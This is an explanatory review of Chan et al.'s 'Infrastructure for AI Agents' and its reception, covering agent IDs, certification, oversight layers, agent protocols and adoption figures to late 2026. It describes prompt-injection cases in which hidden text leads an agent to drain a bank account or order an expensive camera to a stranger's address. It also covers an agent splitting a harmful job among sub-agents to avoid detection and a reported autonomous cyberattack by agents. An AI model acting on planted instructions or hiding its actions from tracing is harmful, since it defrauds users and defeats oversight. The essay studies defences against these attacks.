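# "Infrastructure for AI Agents" by Chan et al.: the proposal and its reception

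## What the paper proposes and the agent economy it expects

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings, such as buying goods online or making phone calls. Much research on making agents safe and useful focuses on the agents themselves, for example by training them to follow instructions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that society will also need systems outside the agents to establish who is accountable for an agent, shape how it interacts with others and help repair the harm when something goes wrong. The authors call these systems agent infrastructure and compare them to the shared protocols that the internet runs on.

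The lead author, Alan Chan, and Markus Anderljung work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their co-authors are Kevin Wei of Harvard Law School, Sihao Huang of Oxford, Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge, Elija Perrier and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. Chan and colleagues posted the first version on 17 January 2025 and revised it on 16 May and 19 June. The paper appeared the same year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

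Chan and colleagues made their central claim more modest between January and June. In the January abstract, they called current tools "largely insufficient". As an example, they said that alignment techniques (methods for getting an AI system to do what people intend) cannot assure anyone that a human will be held accountable when a user tells an agent to break the law. In the body of that draft, they described changes to the AI system as "inapplicable" to many of the problems they had in mind. In June they dropped the example from the abstract and called the same methods "useful, but insufficient", and in the body they said only that such methods "may not be sufficient". In both versions they wrote that, just as the internet relies on HTTPS, infrastructure will be "similarly indispensable" to agents, though the body of the paper has the milder "will likely be crucial". The Centre's web page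 for *Infrastructure for AI Agents* still carries the January abstract.

### What counts as an agent, and what counts as infrastructure

Chan et al. distinguish agents from chatbots, which only talk to their users, because agents interact directly with the world, for example by using a flight-booking site. They also distinguish agents from ordinary software because agents can handle vague instructions. An agent includes the underlying model and whatever gives it basic function, such as memory and the code that lets it call other software.

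An agent instance is one running copy of an agent for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. The authors compare it to a process on a computer, where the same program can run many times at once and the operating system gives each run its own number. Two instances of the same model may serve different people and behave differently, so a website might reasonably allow one and block the other.

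The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as a shop's website, a human or another agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text or images in what the agent reads, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its principal's. In one of the paper's examples, an agent attacked this way drains its user's bank account.

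Agent infrastructure consists of "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. The authors contrast it with system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself through training, prompting or the filtering of training data. In their road safety analogy, driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. Good drivers still need traffic lights because safety at a junction depends on what everyone else does, and speed cameras also restrain drivers whose training had no effect.

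The definition leaves out memory systems and cloud computing, which agents need just to run. It also leaves out laws, regulatory action and civic initiatives, although the authors expect infrastructure to help implement laws. A tool that links an agent to its owner, for example, does not determine who pays for damage the agent causes. The line between infrastructure and system-level work is less clear than the road analogy suggests. Some software frameworks for building agents already include a form of human review, which one could as easily count as part of the agent.

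Within this definition the authors describe nine proposals under three functions.

| Function | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Authenticate a legal identity and link it to an agent or its actions |
| Attribution | Certification | Make, check and revoke claims about an agent's properties or behaviour |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an agent instance and carry information about it |
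| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agent traffic to a digital service apart from other traffic |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag an agent's actions and let someone intervene |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Give agents rules and technical means for exchanging messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents, for example through escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collect reports of harmful events from people and from agents |
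| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions |

### A company run by agents

To show how the pieces would fit together, the authors imagine a company in which agents do or assist with the work of human employees, including operations, research and legal tasks. Human managers use oversight layers to check their agents for malfunctions. A communication protocol and commitment devices let the agents coordinate with each other and with agents at other firms, much as companies sign contracts. Every agent has at least one human who can answer for its actions, and outsiders who deal with the company (or a third-party mediator) can find out who that is. If an agent makes a mistake in, say, updating staff pay, a rollback reverses it, though the authors treat when to use rollbacks as a separate question.

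In January Chan and colleagues called the third of these functions "recourse", and they later renamed it "accountability" without changing the remedy. The new label is more accurate, because knowing which human answers for an agent is a step towards compensation, but a customer who can't enforce a claim against that person still has little recourse.

The authors also expect personal agents to advise people on which insurance to buy or which school to attend, and agents with access to money to start projects and companies and pool funds for them. They think agents may come to mediate so much online activity that almost all software involves one. They also expect scams and disruption of online services, and cite a man who took more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify by automating both how the music was made and how it was played.

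The authors do not discuss how infrastructure might help with mass unemployment, a conspicuous gap given the imaginary company whose agents do the employees' jobs. They exclude such diffuse effects to keep the scope manageable, and write in the conclusion that serious job losses would need wider economic and political responses. They also consider only agents in digital environments.

### The argument for a second place to intervene

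Chan makes the clearest case for agent infrastructure in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a short talk to alignment researchers. Chan grants that alignment is necessary but argues that training may not carry over to new settings, especially when agents meet many different parties over long tasks that no developer could foresee. Competition may also push companies to release agents before they are safe enough. Chan concludes that some deployed agents will be misaligned, so society needs a backup plan.

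The backup is possible because an agent has to act for itself, whereas a chatbot's output reaches the world through its user. To scam somebody online, an agent must contact the victim and arrange for money or bank details to change hands. Chan reasons that if everyone refused to deal with that agent, it would have no effect. People can therefore intervene in the agent's environment when work on the agent itself has failed.

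The first half of this argument has held up well. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), one of them a co-author of the original paper, point to a recent cyberattack that OpenAI agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack fits the second half less well, because Hugging Face never agreed to deal with those agents. Refusing to deal with an agent is effective when it is trying to buy, sell or sign something, since it needs a willing counterparty. A break-in requires no such consent, so preventing one depends on ordinary computer security. Infrastructure could still help trace the attack afterwards. Investigators did trace the agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator who covers their tracks may be harder to find.

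Refusal also has to be nearly universal, since a scammer's agent needs only one payment route that accepts it. Hadfield and colleagues themselves note that an agent shut out of regulated finance might move to cryptocurrency, where transactions are irreversible and nobody checks identity. The competitive pressure that Chan expects to weaken safeguards inside agents could also weaken those outside them if the same companies build both.

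The January abstract makes a second argument, which does not depend on alignment failing. Suppose a user orders a fraud and the agent follows the instructions perfectly. Better instruction-following makes this worse, and the victim still needs to know who gave the order. Training agents to refuse would prevent some frauds, but it would not identify the users behind the rest. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, at least for the tools that link agents to people. It gives little support to commitment devices, whose main purpose is to help agents cooperate.

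The rest of the argument depends on the comparison with HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Chan et al. credit HTTPS with enabling an online retail market worth trillions of dollars. Browsers warn users about sites without it, and the authors suggest that agents could receive similar warnings about other agents that lack certain safeguards. The success of HTTPS is decent evidence that a shared protocol can make strangers willing to trade, but much weaker evidence for the paper's nine particular proposals. HTTPS solved a narrow problem, and shoppers had other protections, such as the American law, also cited in the paper, that lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. Wide use also doesn't prove that a protocol is well designed. The authors list BGP, which routes traffic between networks, alongside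 HTTPS as essential internet infrastructure, yet BGP has no built-in way to verify the routes that networks announce.

After January, the authors added a passage on priorities that clarifies how the nine proposals differ. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the comparison with HTTPS fits it fairly well. An oversight layer helps a company even if no other company adopts it. Commitment devices matter most once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. The authors decline to rank the proposals, and a claim that all nine are indispensable would need a separate argument for each.

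### How far the agent economy had arrived by late 2026

Agents have since spread quickly, but the most quoted figures cover all automated traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that automated traffic made up more than half of the traffic to sites on the company's network, and that AI agents were the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare's data are important because it handles traffic for over a fifth of the web. But the company also sells tools that site owners use to screen bots and charge them for access, and The Stack reported that Cloudflare executives told investors non-human traffic could outnumber human traffic a thousandfold within five years.

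Bots' share of web traffic depends on what one counts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports Cloudflare data showing that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), also using Cloudflare's data, counts all web requests and reports a bot share of 35.5% for July to September. The figures probably differ because a person's browser fetches images and scripts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the page.

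Most of these bots are not agents in Chan's sense. In Cloudflare's report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear call all non-human traffic, which is the majority, "agent traffic". But they also report that AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, and a crawler that copies pages for a training set is not carrying out a task for a user.

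The security firm HUMAN Security counts agents separately from other AI-driven traffic. Osmonbekov cites its finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises the same data, reports that such agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, against 68% for training crawlers. The true share is probably higher, because the filters used to count agents often miss those that imitate human browsing.

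Agents' online activity is also more modest than running companies. In July 2026 HUMAN Security found 43.5% of agent traffic on media sites, 42.0% in e-commerce and 13.4% in travel, still mainly for discovery and research. Consumers seem open to more. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of respondents would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. That is a stated intention, though, and the money going through agents lags well behind it. The research firm PitchBook, whose analyst Rudy Yang spoke to Osmonbekov, estimates that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them, or some $200 billion a year. A startup named Forsy puts the economic value directly attributable to agents at $36 billion. The gap between the two figures suggests that both are rough.

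Hadfield and colleagues describe a bill before the Argentine Congress for companies that humans would own and only agents would operate, and a similar proposal in Delaware.

Yang attributes the slow start to unsolved problems with payments and liability, which keep agents from taking a full part in the online economy. This is one analyst's reading, but it is close to what one would expect from the paper, and it fits the pattern of use. People quickly took up agents for reading and comparing while efforts to build infrastructure for them were, in the judgement of Hadfield and colleagues, still at an early stage. Agents therefore do not seem to need infrastructure to spread, but they may well need it to trade, which is also the narrower role HTTPS played for the web.

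One of the paper's expectations already matches what website operators report. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem that agents act for millions of people while the servers they visit cannot see the user behind them. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a case from practice that fits the paper's vocabulary less well. Sessions can pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an automated assistant, so that the principal and the agent are the same visitor to the shop.

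## Linking agents to responsible people

A shop that takes an order from an AI agent wants to know who pays if the order is a mistake. The agent can't pay, because it is not a legal entity and nobody can sue it. Chan and colleagues' attribution proposals are meant to give the shop somebody to hold responsible, and some reason to trust the agent before taking the order.

### Identity binding

Identity binding means authenticating a legal identity, for example by checking a passport or a company registration, and then linking it to an agent, an instance of that agent, or particular actions. An agent that phones people over the internet could attach its controller's identity to each call, which would make phone scams easier to trace. Chan et al. compare this to how a licence plate and a registry connect a car to a driver. As with a plate, the name need not be public. The identifier might show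 only that a real person is responsible, and a court could obtain the name.

The person linked to an agent doesn't have to take all the blame for what it does. If an employee's agent causes a loss, the manager who reviewed its work and the company may share responsibility. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent entered into a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

Some systems for linking agents to people already exist. Banks must verify their customers' identities, so they can attribute an agent's actions in an account to the account holder. Many other services use OAuth, a protocol that gives a program a token for limited access to a user's account. But some accounts are linked only to a pseudonym, and login systems have no way to record anyone besides the user, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes. There is also no comparable system for agents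 that deal directly with each other. This last gap seems the most serious, given how much trade between agents Chan et al. expect.

Attaching an identity is harder than checking it, because people can strip metadata from a file and sometimes remove watermarks. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the person's name and disclose it under set conditions, much as internet providers share information about their users in criminal investigations. They also doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to a person, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better.

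Chan et al. expect the demand for linking agents to people to come from platforms. Customers on a freelance marketplace may want to know that a person ultimately answers for the work. Streaming services want protection against Sybil attacks like the Spotify royalty fraud, in which one person poses as many people.

### Certification

Knowing who is responsible for an agent lets a counterparty pursue that person if something goes wrong, but it gives little reason to expect good behaviour. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy its user has given it, how capable it is, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Capability matters because stronger agents may be better at prompt injection, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. The counterparty has to verify that the claim is true and that the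 certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, and the certifier needs a way to revoke the certificate.

Auditing companies can partly substitute for certifying agents. An auditor could check that a cloud provider runs only agents that have passed certain safety tests, but this doesn't help if many users modify agents and run them themselves. Certificates are also unnecessary in some cases. For example, a company that receives code from an agent can test the code. Chan and colleagues expect the most demand for certificates in government, regulated fields such as health care, and high-stakes negotiations.

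The main technical limit on certification is what a certifier can know about an agent. Certifiers may struggle to put useful bounds on how likely an agent is to ever break a safety rule, and a certificate that implied otherwise would create false confidence. Claims about future behaviour may also go out of date as the agent keeps running.

The certifier may also fail to do its work. As an example, Chan and colleagues cite the history of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one, using SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a fresh email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each download on a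 separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter entry checks.

| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

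By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites display it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have become more suspicious. The result held after controlling for traffic and type of site. It was weaker, but still statistically significant, among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

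Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, because bad sites have the most to gain from a seal and a certifier funded by their fees has little reason to refuse them. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A larger problem is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested for different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful site had to change something first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some screening of applicants, but they don't explain why the certified sites did worse. If visitors mistook a narrow privacy seal for a general sign of good conduct, users of agents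 will probably make the same mistake.

Chan and colleagues also write that TRUSTe "often did not conduct any such checks whatsoever", which goes further than American regulators alleged. In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of skipping more than 1,000 of its promised annual re-checks between 2006 and January 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The company said this was under 10% of all re-checks in the period, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. The source that Chan and colleagues cite, *Privacy Self-Regulation in Crisis?* by Connolly, Greenleaf and Waters (2014), is harsher than the FTC. It accuses TRUSTe of being a weak link in every scheme it served and describes conflicts of interest and false claims of certification.

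BBBOnLine's sites did better, though with only three failures the difference was not statistically significant. But the programme may be the more worrying precedent for agents because its careful review didn't scale. When Edelman studied it, it had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed to new applicants. Agent instances will be far more numerous than websites, and some will last only seconds. Certifiers will probably have to assess a model or product once and automate the checks on each instance, which leaves more room for the lax practice that Edelman found. He suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing the complaints they receive.

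### Agent IDs

An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for one agent instance, with cryptography to stop others from forging it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and thought IDs were most warranted where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts real people. A counterparty can use the ID to find the agent's certificates and, with permission, the legal identity bound to the agent.

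IDs could also connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. Suppose an agent splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different sub-agent, so that each website receives only one of the requests. If every sub-agent's ID records its parent agent, an investigator can link the requests and reconstruct the job. OAuth tokens can't do this because each works with only one service, and IP addresses can't because they can change or belong to many users at once.

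Counterparties that deal only with agents could require an ID. Requiring one is harder for a service that also handles ordinary software, because ordinary programs don't have these IDs and extending the system to all of them may be infeasible. Separate channels for agents would help. Attackers could also steal IDs, or use a leaked activity log to learn which websites a valuable agent visits and plant prompt injections there.

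### A registry of pseudonyms

Hadfield and colleagues report a more concrete design from a workshop in August 2026. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a principal and issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). The PPID means little by itself, but counterparties can ask the registry to trace the agent to a legal person.

The registry also stores an agent profile, which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. It names the principal and sets out what the agent may do and who approved this. Counterparties can ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or query particular entries in the profile if the agent permits it. A neutral third party can hold sensitive entries in escrow, disclosing them only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm.

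Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a mining company uses an agent to buy satellite images and doesn't want sellers to learn where it plans to dig. The agent offers a seller $80,000. The seller would not have asked for identification for a $40 image, but at this price it worries that the agent has exceeded its instructions and that the agent's owner will cancel the payment after receiving the files. The seller asks the registry for the authorisation entry, the agent consents, and the registry confirms that the agent may spend up to $100,000 on images until the end of the year. The sale goes ahead. A month later the company reverses the payment, and the seller brings the PPID to court.

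| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | A valid PPID, the spending limit and its expiry date | The company's name and its other purchases |
| Registry | The PPID, the open parts of the profile and the seller's query | The company's name, which the escrow holder keeps, and the images |
| Court | The company's name and the full authorisation record, once it has ordered their release | Whether a prompt injection had hijacked the agent, unless someone kept logs |

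The seller now has somebody to sue and good evidence that the agent had authority to buy. But if an attacker had hijacked the agent, the court would still have to decide who bears the loss. The registry also builds a record of who asked about which agent, which could be sensitive.

The term "pairwise" raises another problem. In existing identity standards, it means that each counterparty receives a different identifier for the same user, so counterparties can't match their records. This protects privacy, but if the registry works this way, an agent that cheats ten sellers will look to them like ten unrelated agents. Chan and colleagues want IDs partly to detect harm across platforms, and under this design only the registry or the escrow holder could do that.

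*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more open alternative for "A-corps", agent-run companies like those in the Argentine bill. A national registry would list each company's owners and its public keys, which let anyone check a signature made with the matching private key. An agent would present a signed credential, and the counterparty could verify it in milliseconds. Listing owners in a registry seems reasonable for businesses, whose ownership is often on record anyway, but much less reasonable for a private person's shopping assistant.

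### Users who will not register

The obvious objection is that criminals won't sign up for agent IDs. Chan replies that websites already use software to keep bots out and could use the same software to block every agent without a valid ID. He calls enforcement "an important open question".

How to link agents to responsible people is still an open question. Existing bot detection mostly tries to block automation, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* points out that such detection was not built to confirm that a person has authorised an agent. A more basic problem is that a malicious agent can pretend to be human. A website that can't distinguish agents from people must either let some unregistered agents through or make everyone prove that they are not an agent. Hadfield and colleagues list this burden on people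 among the drawbacks of identity systems.

Chan's reply is strongest for services that already check everyone's identity. A bank won't open an account for an anonymous human, so an agent gains nothing by posing as one, though it might still use a stolen identity. On an open website that asks nobody for identification, an ID requirement for agents will mostly distinguish honest agents from one another. This is still useful because a seller can offer better terms to agents with an accountable principal, but it would do little to stop a determined scammer.

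### Privacy

IDs could also expose the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas, and they conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, illustrates why agents may expose more about their users than web browsers do. Browsing records might show that someone visited several airline websites, while the instructions to an agent might show that the traveller has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

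One reply is to disclose less. A service often needs only proof that an agent has authority to do something, and as Flanagan notes, this doesn't necessarily require the name of the person who granted it. The other reply is to ask for more information only when the stakes are higher. Hadfield and colleagues observe that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would reserve the strictest checks for actions such as opening accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

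These replies answer much of the objection, but the registry design partly weakens them. The agent profile includes an optional "intent" entry, a high-level description of what the agent is trying to achieve, which is the kind of information Flanagan worries about. Escrow would keep it from casual view but would also put many people's plans in one place, where a leak or a broad court order could expose them.

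### Agents that are copied, split or merged

Identity systems for people assume that each person stays one person. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can be cloned, forked into different versions or merged. They say an ID protocol should work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years. They also want the protocol to track each agent's ancestry and permissions, but they don't explain how.

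Copying is the easiest case. If a copy keeps the original's credentials, two agents can spend the same allowance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover a stated scope and cannot be transferred between agents. It also recommends a new check whenever the underlying model changes materially. Under these rules, a copy would have to apply for its own credentials. Merging is harder, because the merged agent may carry permissions from two principals who never agreed to share responsibility.

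Copies also make agents hard to count. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one operator can create many agents that look independent, at almost no cost, and finds that no current standard guarantees that they are distinct. This matters for online votes and reviews. Binding every agent to a principal would solve the problem in principle, since a website could allow one vote per principal. But pairwise pseudonyms would hide whether two agents share a principal unless the registry agreed to disclose it.

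### What exists in late 2026

Most of the official work so far concerns agents inside companies. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan for a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would start with enterprise uses and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is a sensible start, but it excludes strangers' agents, which Chan and colleagues worry about most. The plan drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the demonstration project was then still being planned.

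NIST has endorsed a central part of the proposal. In its August blog post *Back to the Future*, NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Many people instead give an agent their passwords or an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it and so doesn't prove who is using it. NIST concedes that consumer agents are harder to handle, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

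Even within companies, practice is well behind this advice. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. It also argues that OAuth is structurally unable to govern agents that create sub-agents without human oversight. NIST is more optimistic about building on OAuth and points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would pass authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step.

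The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the same problems at its November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports a joint session of two working groups, on OAuth and on identity for software workloads, and a separate session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Participants discussed how OAuth's client identifiers blur the difference between a program and one running instance of it. Chan and colleagues built their agent IDs on that distinction, so participants were discussing the problem the paper starts from but had not yet reached its solution.

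Payment companies have gone further. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which registers agents and issues them dedicated payment tokens so that merchants and banks can recognise an agent's purchases. Card networks are well placed to do this because the banks that issue the cards have already identified the cardholder and can decline a payment. Hadfield and colleagues caution that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents transact and do nothing to stop a rogue agent from accumulating money.

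## Shaping what agents do and repairing harm

Knowing who is responsible for an agent doesn't prevent it from making a bad purchase. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a $60 kettle. Somebody has hidden instructions in a customer review on the shop's website that tell agents to order a $900 camera for delivery to another address. The agent reads the review and places the order. It has a valid ID, a known owner and permission to spend that much, so the attribution tools would detect no problem.

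Chan and colleagues' six remaining proposals deal with cases like this by either shaping what agents do or repairing the harm afterwards.

### A separate entrance for agents

With an agent channel, the shop might give agents a plain feed of products and prices while people keep using the ordinary pages. The separation could go deeper, with a block of internet addresses reserved for agents. Chan and colleagues compare the idea to a guest Wi-Fi network, which lets visitors get online but restricts what unfamiliar devices can do.

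An agent channel could help with the camera order because a bare product feed has fewer places to hide instructions than a web page, though an attacker could still plant them in any text the agent reads. If the shop notices a series of cameras going to one address, it can also close the channel and investigate while human customers keep shopping.

The main weakness is that agents may not use the channel. In 2025 agents still struggled with websites built for people, which made a simpler interface appealing. Chan and colleagues warn that this advantage might not last, so encouraging agents to use channels could be urgent. They suggest limiting how fast anyone can use the human interface and relaxing the limits for agents that use the agent channel.

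The most widely used technology of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents it as an open standard for connecting AI assistants to the systems that hold people's data. A service sets up an MCP server, a small program that offers agents a list of tools, which are functions they can call, such as searching a catalogue or sending an email.

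MCP has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, a fourfold increase during the year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count over 2,500 contributors by November.

The protocol's fifth version came out in July 2026. Each request now identifies the client that sent it, but in the example from the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), it gives only an app's name and version number. A shop that received the camera order this way would learn which program sent it, but not whose agent it was.

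### What agents can do with their tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied public MCP tools to find out what agents can do and which abilities developers want. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and used an AI model to check 73,338 possible servers, which left 19,388 genuine ones offering 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or act on something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

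To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they made up only 36% of the tools available. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

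Downloads are a rough proxy for use because they count installations rather than tool calls and miss servers that run remotely. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The direction of the trend still seems credible, and it is unfavorable for agent channels. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, so MCP also helps agents use interfaces meant for people.

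Meanwhile, website operators have turned to blocking AI crawlers. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe how Cloudflare began in July 2025 to block these crawlers unless a site allows them, with an option to charge for each visit. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person. They propose that agents declare their identity, principal and purpose with each request, and that sites publish their rules in a file called agents.txt and limit the rate of requests. A shop could then notice if an agent that had declared it was buying a kettle tried to buy a camera. But an agent's operator can lie in these declarations, and many honest users won't want to tell every website what they are doing.

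### Checking the order before it goes through

An oversight layer might have stopped the camera order. Its monitor could detect that the item is wrong, the price is 15 times what the user expected and the address is new. It would hold the order and ask the user for approval, and the user would refuse. Banks do something similar when they query an unusual card payment.

The layer also records users' decisions. If the user approves the camera, the shop has evidence that a human agreed to the purchase. Records from many users would show which agents propose the most actions that people reject, and Chan and colleagues suggest insurers could use this information.

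People ignore frequent warnings, so a user who has to approve every purchase will soon approve a camera with as little thought as a kettle. People also tend to trust automated systems without checking them. A second AI system could review the agent's actions instead, but capable monitors are expensive to run and cheaper ones may miss more.

Speed makes this worse: Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures among agents can spread faster than a human can step in. They recommend relying more on operational guardrails and other controls that scale. One such guardrail for a shopping agent could be a fixed rule that the user must approve any new delivery address. This rule would have caught the camera order, and it would interrupt the user rarely enough that they might still read the warning.

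Oversight layers make agents more usable, so companies have good reason to build them, but Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough. A company that earns money when its agent buys things or views advertisements may not want to make it easy for users to limit these activities.

### Messages and promises between agents

Agents that deal with each other need shared rules for communicating, a way to address one another and a protocol to carry messages. They may also need a way to broadcast messages. For example, if a second shopping agent spotted the hidden text in the review, it could warn other agents to avoid the page.

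Attackers could use the same system. Chan and colleagues expect broadcasts to attract spam and expect scammers to use agents' addresses to pick out targets. Malicious text could also spread from agent to agent as a worm. A fake warning would disguise a prompt injection especially well, because warnings are meant to change what the reader does. Blocking and scanning would help, as they do with email.

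Agent2Agent (A2A) is now the leading protocol for this purpose. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents, including those built by different companies, can read the card and send the agent tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let an agent check cryptographically who issued a card.

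According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), A2A moved in August to that foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. Huawei's phone assistant uses the protocol to pass tasks to agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorise payments.

Support for A2A is easier to document than its use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the August announcement repeated that figure. Both come from the protocol's hosts. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that few were deliberately connecting their agents to each other, apart from coding tools that divide a job among several workers. Their sample can't rule out heavy use elsewhere, but it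 suggests that many organisations have backed the standard before they have much need for it.

A2A would not have prevented the camera order either. A hijacked agent still has a genuine card, and its signature would check out.

Commitment devices enforce promises between agents. Chan and colleagues observe that rational parties often fail to cooperate because neither can credibly promise to do its part. Escrow solves this for a simple sale by holding the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Assurance contracts, such as Kickstarter campaigns, collect money only if enough people pledge. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that can transfer funds automatically when certain conditions hold.

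Ordinary escrow would do little in the camera example, because the seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered. It would help only if the terms required the user to confirm the order before the shop received the money. Smart contracts also need a reliable source of information about the physical world, such as whether a parcel arrived. An agent that misunderstands its user might also commit money to something the user doesn't want.

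Chan et al. also consider larger uses. For example, agents that run AI companies might commit not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the other companies' agents do the same. But agents that cooperate well may do so at the expense of outsiders, including people who are less able to use these tools. If sellers' agents could bind each other to high prices, shoppers would pay more.

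### Reporting the attack

Under the incident reporting proposal, both people and agents would file reports, and the system would filter the reports and pass them to somebody who can respond. An agent that read the review without obeying it could send the shop the review's text and location, along with the ID of any agent it saw follow the instructions. Incident reporting would be most useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Even a company that monitors its own agent can't see how that agent's messages affect other people's agents.

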